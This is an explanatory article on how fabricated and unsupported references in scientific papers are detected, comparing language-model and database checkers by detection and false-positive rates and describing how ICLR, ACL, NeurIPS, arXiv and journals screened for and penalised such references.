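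Some errors are easy to spot, such as authors named John Doe and Jane Smith, a date in the future, a conference that does not exist or a DOI that leads nowhere. Others show up only when someone compares several fields with the true record. These include a real title with another paper's authors, a real DOI attached to invented details, and a preprint cited as a conference paper. The errors that take a person the most effort to spot include wholly invented but realistic papers and "near-miss" titles, which differ from a real title by a word or two.

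A program made most of the bad references by altering real ones, and only 108 come from actual papers. Some of the alterations are very small, such as near-miss titles that lost a hyphen or an article, or switched from British to American spelling. Under the benchmark's rules, a checker that accepts "self supervised" for "self-supervised" has missed an error, though few editors would mind the difference.

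The table shows results on the 1,119 references that Kim and colleagues used for their main comparison. Models marked "from memory" saw only the reference and could not look anything up. The last two columns give precision (the share of flags that would be correct) if 2% or 0.39% of all references were bad.

| Checker | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.39% |
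|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 0.218 | 0.043 | 9% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 0.476 | 0.050 | 16% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 0.906 | 0.154 | 11% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 0.916 | 0.161 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4, from memory | 0.767 | 0.228 | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 0.837 | 0.411 | 4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 0.967 | 0.478 | 4% | 0.8% |
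| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 0.911 | 0.702 | 3% | 0.5% |
| bibtex-updater | 0.820 | 0.051 | 25% | 6% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.990 | 0.037 | 35% | 9% |

Swapped authors and near-miss titles were the hardest types for the models. The median model caught 52% of the swapped author lists and 67% of the near-miss titles, but at least 81% of every other main type. A reference with swapped authors has a real title and names real researchers in the field, so only someone who remembers who wrote that paper will notice the error.

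These rates are reported to three decimal places, but they are not that stable. Changing the wording of the instructions moved GPT-5.1's false-positive rate from 58% to 21% on a sample of 150 references. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 7% in May 2026 to 15% in September with the same instructions and references, apparently because the service behind the model's name had changed. The ranking of models changed less. The newest model tested, Opus 4.7, came out in April 2026, and later models may well do better.

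### When a missing record counts as proof

Two models wrongly flagged more references when they could look them up than when they judged from memory. Allowing GPT-5.1 up to five database searches per reference raised its detection rate from 84% to 97%, but also raised its false-positive rate from 41% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could call a reference-checking program, had a false-positive rate of 43%, compared with 13% in a run from memory in the same period. According to Kim and colleagues, the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing.

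To test this explanation, they removed the language model and applied fixed rules to the results of three databases: Crossref, which registers DOIs; OpenAlex, a general index of scholarship; and the preprint server arXiv. Flagging a reference when at least one database lacked a matching title caught 83.5% of the bad references but also flagged 72.9% of the good ones. Requiring at least two databases to lack a match lowered these rates to 41.7% and 20.1%, and requiring all three lowered them to 25.1% and 4.9%.

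On average, each database failed to match 33% of the real papers. This figure is the sum of the three false-positive rates divided by three, because a real paper missing from one database is flagged under one rule, a paper missing from two is flagged under two, and so on. Some of the gaps are by design, since Crossref can't contain a paper that never had a DOI, and only 46% of the real references in the benchmark came with one. A missing record in one database is therefore very weak evidence that a work does not exist.

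An empty result can also mean the database was down. During the tests, Semantic Scholar, another index, rejected every request made with the team's access key. A program that treats a failed request as "no record found" will flag real papers for as long as the fault lasts.

Flagging a reference only when all three databases lack its title avoids most false alarms but misses three-quarters of the bad references, because most bad references have a title that matches a real paper. A better rule also flags a reference when a database has the work but its details differ from the reference's. When only one database lacks the work, the software should leave the decision to a person.

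The false alarm rate also depends on what people cite. GPT-5.1 with a checking program wrongly flagged 47% of real references on the machine learning papers, but 4.5% on a separate set of journal articles, which the databases cover well.

### New papers look like fabricated ones

Kim and colleagues also tested the models on 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them too recent to be in the models' training data. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 76%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 10% to 60%. Eight of the twelve models wrongly flagged more than half of the recent papers. These models seem to flag a paper as fabricated whenever they don't recognize it. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 stayed near their earlier rates, at 12% and 7%. They may have been trained on these papers, so the result doesn't prove that they handle unfamiliar work better.

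Models did worst on references to biomedical papers from 2026. Nearly every model wrongly flagged at least 95% of the real ones, and in 89% of those false alarms the stated reason was the date, for example "2026 is in the future". GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 100% of the real 2026 references but only 10.5% of those to biomedical papers from 2021 to 2023, so the subject was not the problem.

Telling GPT-5.1 that its knowledge has a cutoff date stopped it from flagging real recent papers, mainly because it gave no verdict on 94% of the recent references. It also gave no verdict on 53% of the older ones, which it should have been able to judge.

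Searching doesn't fully solve the problem, because databases take weeks or months to add new preprints, and until then a checker may flag a real preprint as fabricated. Yet checking matters most for recent papers, because chatbots fabricate references to recent work more often than to older work.

### The checker that grew up with the test

Reizinger's program bibtex-updater, used alone or followed by a language model, gets the best results in the table. It applies the better rule for missing records. It looks up each reference in several databases, flags it if the work is missing or the details conflict, and leaves it undecided if the evidence is unclear. But Reizinger and his colleagues developed the program alongside the benchmark's list of error types, and some of the benchmark's tests mirror the program's steps. They therefore left it out of their ranking and treat its scores as an upper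 bound.

On the benchmark, bibtex-updater caught 98.5% of swapped author lists. Kim and colleagues also ran it on references that ChatGPT had written for literature reviews on 42 topics and that other researchers had checked by hand. It caught all 139 fabricated works, but only 3 of the 12 real works with wrong authors. Twelve cases are too few for a precise rate, but they rule out a true rate near 98.5%. The program wrongly flagged 11% of real biomedical papers and left 71% undecided.

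In the two-stage version, bibtex-updater settled 882 of the 1,119 references in the main set and passed the other 237 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could search databases. Sonnet called 151 of them bad and two good, and left 84 undecided, which the scoring counted as flags. Flagging all 237 without using a language model would have given almost the same result. The language model was more useful on biomedical papers, where bibtex-updater leaves many references undecided. The two stages together settled all 152 real references there and wrongly flagged 19% of them.

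### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a conference runs Claude Sonnet 4.6 over 10,000 references, of which 2%, or 200, are bad. With a detection rate of 0.916 it flags 183 of the bad ones. With a false-positive rate of 0.161 it also flags 1,578 of the 9,800 good ones. Only 183 of its 1,761 flags are correct, or 10%. In general, with detection rate *d*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

precision = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

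Kim and colleagues treat a base rate of 2% as realistic for a conference but say that published studies give only a rough estimate. A rate of 2% looks too high for fabricated references. Russinovich and colleagues usually found rates below 1%, and Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.39% for arXiv in August 2025. At 0.39%, 39 of the 10,000 references would be bad. The two-stage checker catches 99% of bad references but also flags 3.7% of good ones. It would flag nearly all of the 39 along with 369 good references, so fewer than 10% of its flags would be correct.

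Catching more bad references hardly helps at this point. The odds that a flag is correct are

(*d* / *f*) × *b* / (1 − *b*),

so raising the detection rate from 0.82 to 0.99 improves them by a fifth, while halving the false-positive rate doubles them. For half of the flags to be correct at a base rate of 0.39%, the checker would have to wrongly flag fewer than about one good reference in 250. None of the checkers in the table comes close.

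CiteVerifier wrongly flagged 1,791 of 2.2 million references, a false-positive rate of about 0.08%. Yet only 29% of its flags were correct, because it found so few bad references, about one in 3,000. Xu and colleagues also used the same program to check references written by chatbots, about half of which were invalid. In a sample of 400 flags from that test, 392 were correct, or 98%. Most of the difference between 29% and 98% comes from how common invalid references were in each set.

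If its false-positive rate held, the two-stage checker would have wrongly flagged about 81,000 of the 2.2 million references from published papers. The 16 people who spent a month on CiteVerifier's flags would have needed more than two and a half years to check these 81,000 references.

CiteVerifier raises so few false alarms because it searches widely and checks only whether the title exists, so it accepts a real title with invented authors, the wrong year or a DOI that belongs to another paper. The rule that flagged a reference only if all three databases lacked the title works in much the same way, and it caught just 25% of the bad references in HALLMARK. That comparison is rough, because HALLMARK includes equal numbers of each type of error, and some types may be rare in practice. Of 72 bad references that Kim and colleagues collected from earlier audits, 40 were wholly invented works,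 which title checks are good at catching. But those audits relied partly on title checks, including CiteVerifier's, so they would have undercounted the errors that title checks miss.

False alarms are a smaller problem for authors than for conferences. In a paper with 40 good references, the two-stage checker would wrongly flag one or two on average, and an author who has the cited works at hand can dismiss them in minutes. If a conference ran it on every submission, it would wrongly flag at least one reference in about 78% of such papers, assuming that the errors are independent. CiteVerifier would do so in about 3%. Kim and colleagues point out that a flag is an accusation against a named author, so someone has to check it before anyone acts on it.

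### Whether a wrong detail makes a reference fabricated

Checkers disagree partly because their makers define what to look for differently. The table compares three checkers' definitions with the one that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, gave its area chairs in 2026, as Kim and colleagues report it.

| Fault in the reference | CiteVerifier | RefChecker | CiteAudit | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
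| No such work | Flag | Flag | Flag | Fabricated |
| Real title, mostly wrong authors | Pass | Flag | Flag | Not fabricated |
| Real work, wrong conference | Pass | Pass | Flag | Not fabricated |

Other conferences have different rules. In 2026, ICLR, another machine learning conference, acted on both references to nonexistent documents and references with "egregiously incorrect" details, without distinguishing between the two. ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, made fabricated references grounds for rejection but did not define what counts as fabricated.

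Which checker scores best depends on whether a real work cited with incorrect details counts as a bad reference. In four of HALLMARK's 14 error types, the cited work exists but the reference gives the wrong venue, mislabels a preprint or leaves out authors. These types make up 27% of the bad references in a second set of 831. Kim and colleagues scored 20 versions of the checkers on that set with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for guesses. When a flag on these four types counted as correct, the two-stage checker came first with 0.94, and bibtex-updater alone scored 0.74. When it counted as a false accusation, bibtex-updater came first with 0.69, and the two-stage checker fell to 0.67. The two-stage checker's score dropped more because it had flagged 99% of these references, while bibtex-updater had flagged 60%.

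The definition probably matters even more than this suggests. Kim and colleagues describe the other ten types as works that do not exist, but several of those types are real papers with one thing changed, such as the author list, the year or a word in the title. In the main set of 1,119 references, only about a quarter to a third of the bad ones have a title that matches no real paper. Under ICML's definition, most of the rest would be ordinary errors.

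There are good reasons to count wrong authors as fabrication. An invented author list is typical of chatbot output, suggests that whoever cited the paper never looked at its first page, and credits the wrong people. But people made many bibliographic errors long before chatbots. Most of the suspicious references in *Testing Our Foundations* turned out to be ordinary irregularities or valid variants, and only 30, in 14 papers, contained fabricated information. Treating every wrong detail as fabrication would mean falsely accusing many authors.

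The definition also changes the base rate, and therefore the precision. Suppose 20% of references had a wrong detail, a little under the 24% that De Lacey's team found in medical journals. If Sonnet caught ordinary slips as well as it catches HALLMARK's errors, 59% of its flags would be correct instead of 10%. A checker that is poor at detecting fabrication can therefore still be decent at proofreading. It would make sense for software to report what is wrong with each reference, such as "no such work" or "authors don't match", and for conferences to penalize only references to works that a person has searched for and failed to find.

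## What happened when venues screened for fabricated references

In late 2025 GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells a reference checker, ran it on 300 papers under review at ICLR 2026. Esau, Shmatko and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* that the checker flagged 90 papers and that people then confirmed fabricated references in 50. Three to five reviewers had read each of the 50, and most had missed the problem. One paper with an average rating of 8 out of 10 credited a real article, "Segment everything everywhere all at once", to ten people who had not written it. But 45 of the 50 papers averaged below 5, so reviewers would probably have rejected most of them anyway.

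GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, told Goldman that ICLR had hired the company to check submissions (*NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, 2026).

### How ICLR handled the flags

Until then, ICLR had relied mainly on its area chairs, senior researchers who each oversee the reviews of a batch of papers. During the review period, ICLR said in a statement that fabricated references violated its code of ethics. The penalty was desk rejection, which removes a paper without a decision on its merits.

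The program chairs, who run the conference, describe the screening in ICLR's retrospective. Software extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in several bibliographic databases and on the web. Area chairs checked the flagged references, and the program chairs then rechecked them all by hand, so at least three people looked at every flagged paper. The program chairs desk-rejected each paper with a confirmed fabrication and let its authors appeal.

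They say the software had a significant false-positive rate, and give translated titles as an example.

Naddaf and Quill report that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000, or 1.3%. About 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references. If both figures describe the same stage of screening, the average flagged manuscript had nine suspicious references out of about 36. That seems high, since most affected papers in other audits had only one or a few. The 1,000 may be the manuscripts that remained after someone cleared the obvious false alarms.

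ICLR has not disclosed how many papers it rejected for fabricated references. The chairs told Naddaf and Quill that they had rejected every paper with a confirmed case but declined to say how many there were. In their retrospective, the chairs reported 779 desk rejections for all causes among 19,525 valid submissions and attributed the high rate partly to the screening. The number rejected for fabricated references is therefore below 779, or 4% of submissions. Authors also withdrew 5,042 papers, some perhaps because the screening had flagged them.

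Three checks protect authors less than it might seem, because the checkers are likely to run similar searches. All three could fail to find a real work that no database lists, and only an appeal would then save the paper. The retrospective gives no figures for appeals.

### Accepted papers at ACL and NeurIPS

ACL 2026 ran its software much later, on the camera-ready versions of accepted papers, which are the final files submitted for publication. By then, reviewers had spotted many fabricated references, and the conference had desk-rejected the submissions that contained them. According to ACL's program chairs, senior organizers checked every reference the software flagged and confirmed that more than 100 accepted papers cited works that did not exist. The chairs rejected all of these papers, though they knew that some authors might already have made travel plans.

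After a meeting with ACL's executive, they updated their statement to say that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process. This seems to leave the rejections in place. Authors could correct their references, but their papers would need a new round of review. That is harsher than letting them fix the references and publish, but milder than a ban. Reviewers may also have to assess more than 100 papers that their colleagues had already found good enough. Screening at submission, before review, would have avoided most of this waste.

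In 2025, NeurIPS told its reviewers to flag hallucinations and left the screening to them. In January 2026, after the conference, GPTZero announced that it had scanned more than 4,000 accepted papers and found over 100 fabricated references in at least 53 of them. The NeurIPS board replied that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, the papers' content was "not necessarily invalidated". It gave the example of an author who partly describes a real work to a chatbot and asks for a formatted reference.

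GPTZero has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells the checker and had ICLR as a customer. Its report on ICLR ends by inviting readers to try the product. Its claims about the checker deserve the most suspicion. The company told Goldman that the tool is more than 99% accurate, but Shi and colleagues measured a detection rate of 72%, and GPTZero itself confirmed only 50 of the 90 ICLR papers it had flagged. The fabrications are easier to trust because the ICLR report lists one for each paper, with a link, so anyone can look them up. For NeurIPS, GPTZero's figure is well below the one paper in twenty that Russinovich and colleagues reported.

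### The hours behind the flags

A person has to check every flagged reference, and fabricated ones take the longest. For example, one paper cited "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", supposedly from a 2021 conference on operating systems. Xu and colleagues searched for it and found nothing, so they went through the conference's complete proceedings to confirm that the paper wasn't there.

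Xu and colleagues had 16 research assistants check each of the 2,530 flags at least twice over a month, but don't report how many hours this took. If all 16 worked full time, at 160 hours each, the job took 2,560 hours, or about an hour per flag and three and a half hours per invalid reference found. If they spent a quarter of their time on it, the job took about 15 minutes per flag and 52 minutes per invalid reference.

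| Screening | What people checked | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| *Testing Our Foundations* | 464 references | 30 (6%) |
| Xu and colleagues | 2,530 references | 739 (29%) |
| Esau and colleagues, ICLR sample | 90 papers | 50 (56%) |
| Naddaf and Quill, the most suspicious of 4,000 | 100 papers | 65 (65%) |

The rates for papers are higher partly because a paper counts as confirmed if any one of its flagged references is bad. People can't always settle a case. Naddaf and Quill cleared 22 of their 100 papers but could not decide on 13, some of which cited articles said to be in regional journals in other languages.

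At the faster of the two rates, Xu and colleagues' assistants took about seven and a half minutes per check. At that pace, one person would need about 1,100 hours to check each of ICLR's 9,000 flags once, and about 3,400 hours to check each one three times. ICLR's organizers probably worked faster, since a reference with an obviously invented author list takes only a minute to confirm. Even at one minute per check, checking every flag three times would take 450 hours.

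Of the researchers Xu and colleagues surveyed, 70.2% strongly supported automated screening. With screening, reviewers no longer have to check that references exist, but much of the work then falls on area chairs and program chairs, who are also volunteers at most conferences.

### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a heavier penalty, a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model had written. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, include fabricated references and chatbot comments left in the text. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's work before arXiv will take it.

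Dietterich made the announcement in a thread on X. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, notes that it was not on a formal arXiv page but thinks researchers should treat it as real. By July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, had described the same threshold to CERN Courier (2026). An algorithm picks out suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about those it misses. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, one offense is enough for a penalty, but a section chair must confirm a moderator's flag, and authors can appeal.

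A *Times Higher Education* headline described arXiv's ban for authors submitting AI content as "welcome but unenforceable". Full enforcement would probably be very hard, at least. The results of Zhao and colleagues imply that by 2025 nearly 4% of arXiv papers contained a fabricated reference. Banning everyone who wrote one of these papers would remove many active researchers from the site, and a person would have to confirm every case. arXiv will probably ban only researchers whose papers are the most blatant and those whom readers report, so most offenders are unlikely to be banned.

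### What journals and publishers do

Many publishers now screen submissions. IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's software for all the journals it owns, and Frontiers has built its own tool, which flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts. *谁的锅？* ("Whose Fault Is It?"; 李 and 梅, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for the *Science* journals said they already check references automatically and had not found fabricated references in any of their published papers.

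Publishers respond differently to fabricated references. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions that contain them. Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject the manuscript, or ask for a revision if the conclusions still hold and nothing suggests wider misconduct. Individual editors can be stricter. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 over fabricated references. She does not let the authors resubmit the work.

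Publishers may correct or retract a paper after publication. Springer Nature corrects a paper if the authors can document how the error arose, for example through a translation tool, and show that the rest is reliable. It retracted a machine learning book after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references, according to Tay. A few cases have had consequences beyond the paper. When a journal retracted an article on fertility in Hong Kong in December 2025, the senior author had already stepped down as an associate dean, according to 李 and 梅.

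One journal also notified the people whose names had appeared in fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes an email from the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* to the scholar Sarah Richardson, who was surprised to receive it.

These cases are exceptions. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, publishers had not acted on 98.4% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit, which leaves about 45 on which they had. Most publishers could not yet have known the audit's results, so the figure shows how seldom they had found the problem themselves or acted on a complaint, not how they respond after receiving a list. Topaz and colleagues want publishers to check references automatically before peer review and to screen the papers they have already published.

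Volunteers, rather than venues, do some of this screening. The neuroscientist Michał Wójcik has found more than 500 papers citing DOIs that lead nowhere or to the wrong work. He checked them by hand and reported them on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers.

### How heavy the penalty should be

Dietterich argues that if authors did not check what the model wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper". ACL's chairs add that later authors may copy a fabricated reference, and that anyone who cites a work asserts a relationship between it and their own. Cabanac, who reported the garbled reference in the dental journal, compares a paper with fabricated references to "a plane flying with inexistent bolts".

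There is some evidence that fabricated references accompany weak research. Most of the affected ICLR papers that GPTZero listed had poor ratings, and manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had a much higher rate of fabrication than those they accepted. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research-integrity director, says such references more often than not reflect broader problems with the content. But reviewers reject most weak papers anyway, so the penalty matters most for papers like the 100 at ACL, which reviewers had judged worth publishing.

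Others defend milder treatment, arguing that most cases are small and unintended. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz told ThePrint (*1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation*, 2026) that many were probably honest mistakes. Innocent errors of the kind the NeurIPS board described do happen. In July 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted a commentary on the aging brain because most of its dozen or more references could not be found. According to 李 and 梅, the authors had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed identifiers to format as references and did not check the result. They presumably had real papers in mind, but the retraction is still easy to defend because readers could not tell which papers those were, and the authors had also broken the journal's rules by using AI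 to make a figure.

A colleague of the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis described fabricated references as "very much typos" that leave a paper's conclusions unchanged. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* mocks the NeurIPS board for a similar attitude. In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis takes his colleague's remark as a sign that many references serve no purpose, and he wants venues to require fewer. If a paper loses nothing when a source turns out not to exist, the authors had little reason to cite that source.

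Spinellis is skeptical of detection and punishment, and considers a technical fix. Each paper would contain an embedded copy of the official record for every DOI it cites, and software would compare these records with the registry. That would make checking quick and accurate for works that have DOIs. But fewer than half of the real references in the HALLMARK benchmark included a DOI, so people would still have to look up many of the rest.

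Oddly, an author can lose a publication over a fabricated reference but is rarely penalized for citing a real source that does not support the claim. Venues punish fabrication more heavily largely because they can prove it, but the real source can mislead readers more, since those who find it may assume that it says what the author claims.

Naddaf and Quill describe a proposal by David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini to make the penalty depend on how a reference is used. Fabricated references would count as misconduct when they serve as data, as in a literature review, where inventing a source amounts to inventing evidence. This is fairer than a uniform rule, but someone has to judge the role of each reference, which takes more time. A conference with 1,000 flagged manuscripts and a fixed timetable can't investigate each author's intentions. For conferences, rejection with the right to resubmit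 seems a reasonable default, with bans only for authors who repeatedly submit fabricated references or include many in a paper. Journals have more time and could let authors correct one or two references in an otherwise sound paper.

### Whether authors now submit fewer fabrications

Removing papers lowers the number of fabricated references in the proceedings. It would matter more if authors submitted them at a lower rate, since people would also have fewer flags to check. Nobody has published a measurement of whether that rate fell after a venue began screening. No audit so far shows a fall, although the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested in November 2026 that fabricated references "may be a thing of the past".

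The existing counts come too early to show whether ICLR's rejections and arXiv's ban reduced fabrication. At SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, *Testing Our Foundations* found 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. The rate of fabrication in biomedical papers was still rising slowly in early 2026, from 51.3 to 56.9 per 10,000 papers. But The Decoder notes that papers usually take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so authors submitted most of those papers between June and November 2025, before either measure.

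ICLR's submissions are public, so an outside team could compare those for 2026 with those for 2027. The team would have to use the same software for both years, confirm the flags by hand, and include rejected papers. It would also need to track a similar conference that did not screen, because newer models fabricate fewer references and the rate of fabrication might have fallen anyway. If the share of submissions with fabricated references fell from 5% to 2.5%, checking about 900 papers from each year would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. At ICLR's flag rate and 15 minutes per flag, those 1,800 papers would take about 200 hours, and the comparison conference would take about another 200.

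## How software checks that a source supports the claim

SciFact, a 2020 collection of scientific claims for testing software, includes the claim that Nigerian doctors are the largest group among doctors in the United States who trained in sub-Saharan Africa. The paper paired with the claim is real and on the right topic, but its abstract includes only the finding that Nigerian doctors had the largest increase, and the group that grows most isn't always the largest. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* that a model they had trained to catch such errors accepted the claim.

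An existence check would also have passed the reference. To catch the error, software has to isolate the claim, obtain the cited paper, find the relevant passage, judge whether it supports the claim, and show the evidence for its verdict, and it can fail at any of these steps.

### Isolating the claim

A reference usually applies to the sentence that contains it. In *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (2024), Sarol, Ming and colleagues had five life science students examine 3,063 citations of 100 highly cited papers and mark the text that each citation applied to. The sentence containing the reference made up 90% of what they marked, and a model trained for the task did no better than always selecting that sentence.

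Some sentences mean little on their own ("this group is now the largest") or make several claims at once. *BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that sometimes rewrites the sentence before judging it. A language model reduces it to a single self-contained claim, replacing pronouns but keeping exactly what the citing author attributes to the source.

Sentences with several references are harder to check. Suppose an author writes that more doctors are leaving Nigeria, Ghana and Kenya, and cites one paper on each country. If software compares each paper with the whole sentence, it will find only partial support in each, although the author has sourced the sentence well. If it compares the sentence with all the papers together, it would miss a fourth, irrelevant one. Huang and colleagues removed the parts of each sentence that belonged to other references, but this works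 only when it is clear which reference each part belongs to. In 13.6% of the citations that Sarol and colleagues studied, the annotators couldn't tell what the author was citing the paper for. This was the most common fault they recorded, and it often occurred where a sentence cited a group of references.

### Getting the cited paper

At the access rates Mocan and colleagues found, software could read about 34 of the 40 sources cited in a computer science paper, but only 14 of 40 in a biomedical one.

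Abstracts are much easier to get than full papers, and many checkers use only abstracts. But an abstract can't settle the claim about Nigerian doctors. Calculating an increase requires the totals, so the full paper probably shows which group is the largest, and the claim may be true. A checker that has only the abstract should report that there isn't enough information. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, similarly instructs its checker not to treat a failure to obtain a source as a contradiction. Without that rule, software would penalize authors for citing work behind a paywall.

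When BibAgent can't read a paper, it collects freely available papers that cite it, extracts what each one says about it, and groups similar statements. Each group gets a weight *γ*, based on how often other papers cite its members and on the standing of their journals, and the weights add up to 1. A language model then gives each group a vote *v* of +1 if its statement supports the author's claim, −1 if it contradicts the claim and 0 otherwise. The score is

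*V* = Σ *v* × *γ*.

BibAgent accepts the claim if *V* is above 0.3 and flags it if *V* is below −0.3. It gives no verdict on scores in between, or when it has fewer than six citing papers.

Li and colleagues tested this method on 3,810 invented errors. GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 80.3% of them, compared with 36.2% when it searched the web for a substitute for the missing paper. The conditions were favorable because every source was the most-cited recent article in a leading journal, so many papers cited it. A typical source may not have six citing papers that are free to read.

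Those papers can also be wrong, like the 94 of 96 systematic reviews that cited Stang's criticism of the Newcastle–Ottawa scale as an endorsement. If BibAgent couldn't read the criticism and weighted all 96 reviews equally, *V* would be 94/96 − 2/96, or 0.96, even if the other two reviews contradicted the claim. That is far above the 0.3 needed to accept it. BibAgent's other confidence tests might still stop it from giving a verdict, but they can't reveal that most of the reviews are wrong. When authors copy from one another, the method mainly measures whether the latest author has copied the usual version. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can reproduce collective misconceptions.

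### Finding the passage

When BibAgent has the full text of a cited paper, it splits the text into paragraphs, picks the ten closest in meaning to the citing sentence, and uses a slower model to cut these to three. It then divides the three paragraphs into overlapping windows of three sentences. For each window, a small model estimates the probability that the window supports the citing sentence and the probability that it contradicts it.

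BibAgent accepts the citation if the highest probability of support is above 0.9 and flags it if the highest probability of contradiction is above 0.9. If the result is unclear, BibAgent adds the sentences before and after the author's sentence and tries again. For the remaining cases, a large model reads the three paragraphs five times, and at least three of the five verdicts must agree.

A passage saying that Nigerian doctors had the largest increase shares most of its words with the claim that Nigerian doctors are the largest group. If the small model put the probability of support at 0.92, BibAgent would accept the claim without running the large model. At 0.85, BibAgent would run the large model, which might detect the difference.

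The search can also miss the evidence. Sarol and colleagues used software to retrieve 20 sentences from each cited paper, but it missed almost half of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence. The final verdict was correct 63% of the time when the software had found at least one marked sentence and 51% when it had found none. *Enhancing quotation accuracy assessment with Chatpdf*, which tested an early tool on 398 medical quotations, found a similar weakness. For the 310 quotations that the source fully supported, the tool gave a comprehensive answer 84.5% of the time but comprehensively highlighted the evidence only 67.7% of the time.

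Giving a model the whole paper doesn't always help. One model that Huang and colleagues tested did slightly worse with the full text than with the abstract and ten selected sentences. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5 did much better with full papers, diagnosing 92.1% of invented errors, but BibAgent's staged search raised this to 98.8%.

Some claims can't be checked against a single passage. An author might write that a trial didn't follow its patients after discharge, and cite the trial. A reader can confirm this only by going through the whole paper, but BibAgent's large model is given just three paragraphs. Other claims depend on a table or figure, and the totals for Nigerian doctors may well be in one. Sarol and colleagues describe such cases as fairly common but left them out of their study, so their results don't show how software handles them.

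### Reaching a verdict and showing the evidence

*CompareDR* uses four main verdicts: supported, partially supported, contradicted, and insufficient material. A source that backs only one part of a claim counts as partial support. The benchmark separately assesses whether other evidence shows that the claim is true, but that evidence can't improve the citation's verdict. For example, a later census showing that Nigerian doctors are the largest group would confirm the claim, but the abstract still wouldn't support it.

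Secondary citations are difficult for the opposite reason. If an author cites a review for a finding the review took from an earlier study, the review's text may match the claim exactly. Sarol and colleagues' annotators found secondary citations in 2.7% of cases, but the team counted them as accurate when training its software because their content usually was. To catch them, a checker has to detect that the supporting passage itself cites another work.

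Huang and colleagues describe a related method by Liu and colleagues (2021), which looks for authors who cite an original study but copy their description of it from a later paper. When an author cites both papers, the software compares the author's sentence about the study with the later paper's sentence about it, and flags a possible copy if their similarity is above 0.9. The method would miss an author who copies from the later paper without citing it.

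A source can also support a claim and still be a poor basis for it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on health misinformation, treats this as a separate question that depends on the source's study design, date and population. Most of the checkers described here only check whether the source's text matches the claim, though BibAgent also looks for retracted sources and for correlations that an author has presented as causes.

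A person reviewing a flagged reference needs to see the evidence. RefLens, a checker by Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), shows the exact words from the source for each reference. The 35 people who tried it rated it highly for trust, but those ratings don't measure whether its verdicts were right.

Models sometimes invent quotations, which software can catch with a simple text search. *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* (2026) searched the source text for each quotation that a model gave as evidence, then searched again with spaces and punctuation removed, so that a different kind of hyphen wouldn't make a real quotation look invented. A match proves that the words are in the source but not that they support the claim, so the sentence about the largest increase in Nigerian doctors would pass too.

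### How well checkers do in tests

The highest scores come from Li and colleagues' own benchmark. They took one recent article from each of 254 fields and had a language model write 25 sentences per article that cite it for something it doesn't support. A second model and human experts then checked these sentences. The 6,350 errors include reversed findings, results applied to the wrong population and correlations presented as causes. With the full text available, BibAgent correctly diagnosed 98.8% of them using GPT-5 and 100% using Gemini 3 Pro.

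These scores count an error as diagnosed if any of three attempts was right. If the attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the score would be 1 − (1 − *p*)³, so a score of 98.8% would need a *p* of only 77%. Repeated attempts by one model tend to fail on the same items, so the success rate for a single attempt is probably between 77% and 98.8%.

Every item in the benchmark is also an error, so the test can't show how often BibAgent would wrongly flag a good citation. However, a correct diagnosis requires BibAgent to explain the error, not just flag it. Li and colleagues designed some of the errors to require a broad understanding of the paper, but models that saw only three paragraphs caught nearly all of those errors. Either the search was very good at finding the right paragraphs, or the errors were easier than intended.

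Huang and colleagues compared checkers on simplified claims and on real citations. The simplified claims came from SciFact, which takes sentences that cite a paper, reduces each to a single statement and pairs it with an abstract. The real citations were 222 of those that Smith and Cumberledge had checked by hand in leading science journals. The score was the average F1 across the three verdicts (supported, contradicted and not enough information), where F1 combines the detection rate *d* and precision *P* for a verdict:

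F1 = 2 × *d* × *P* / (*d* + *P*).

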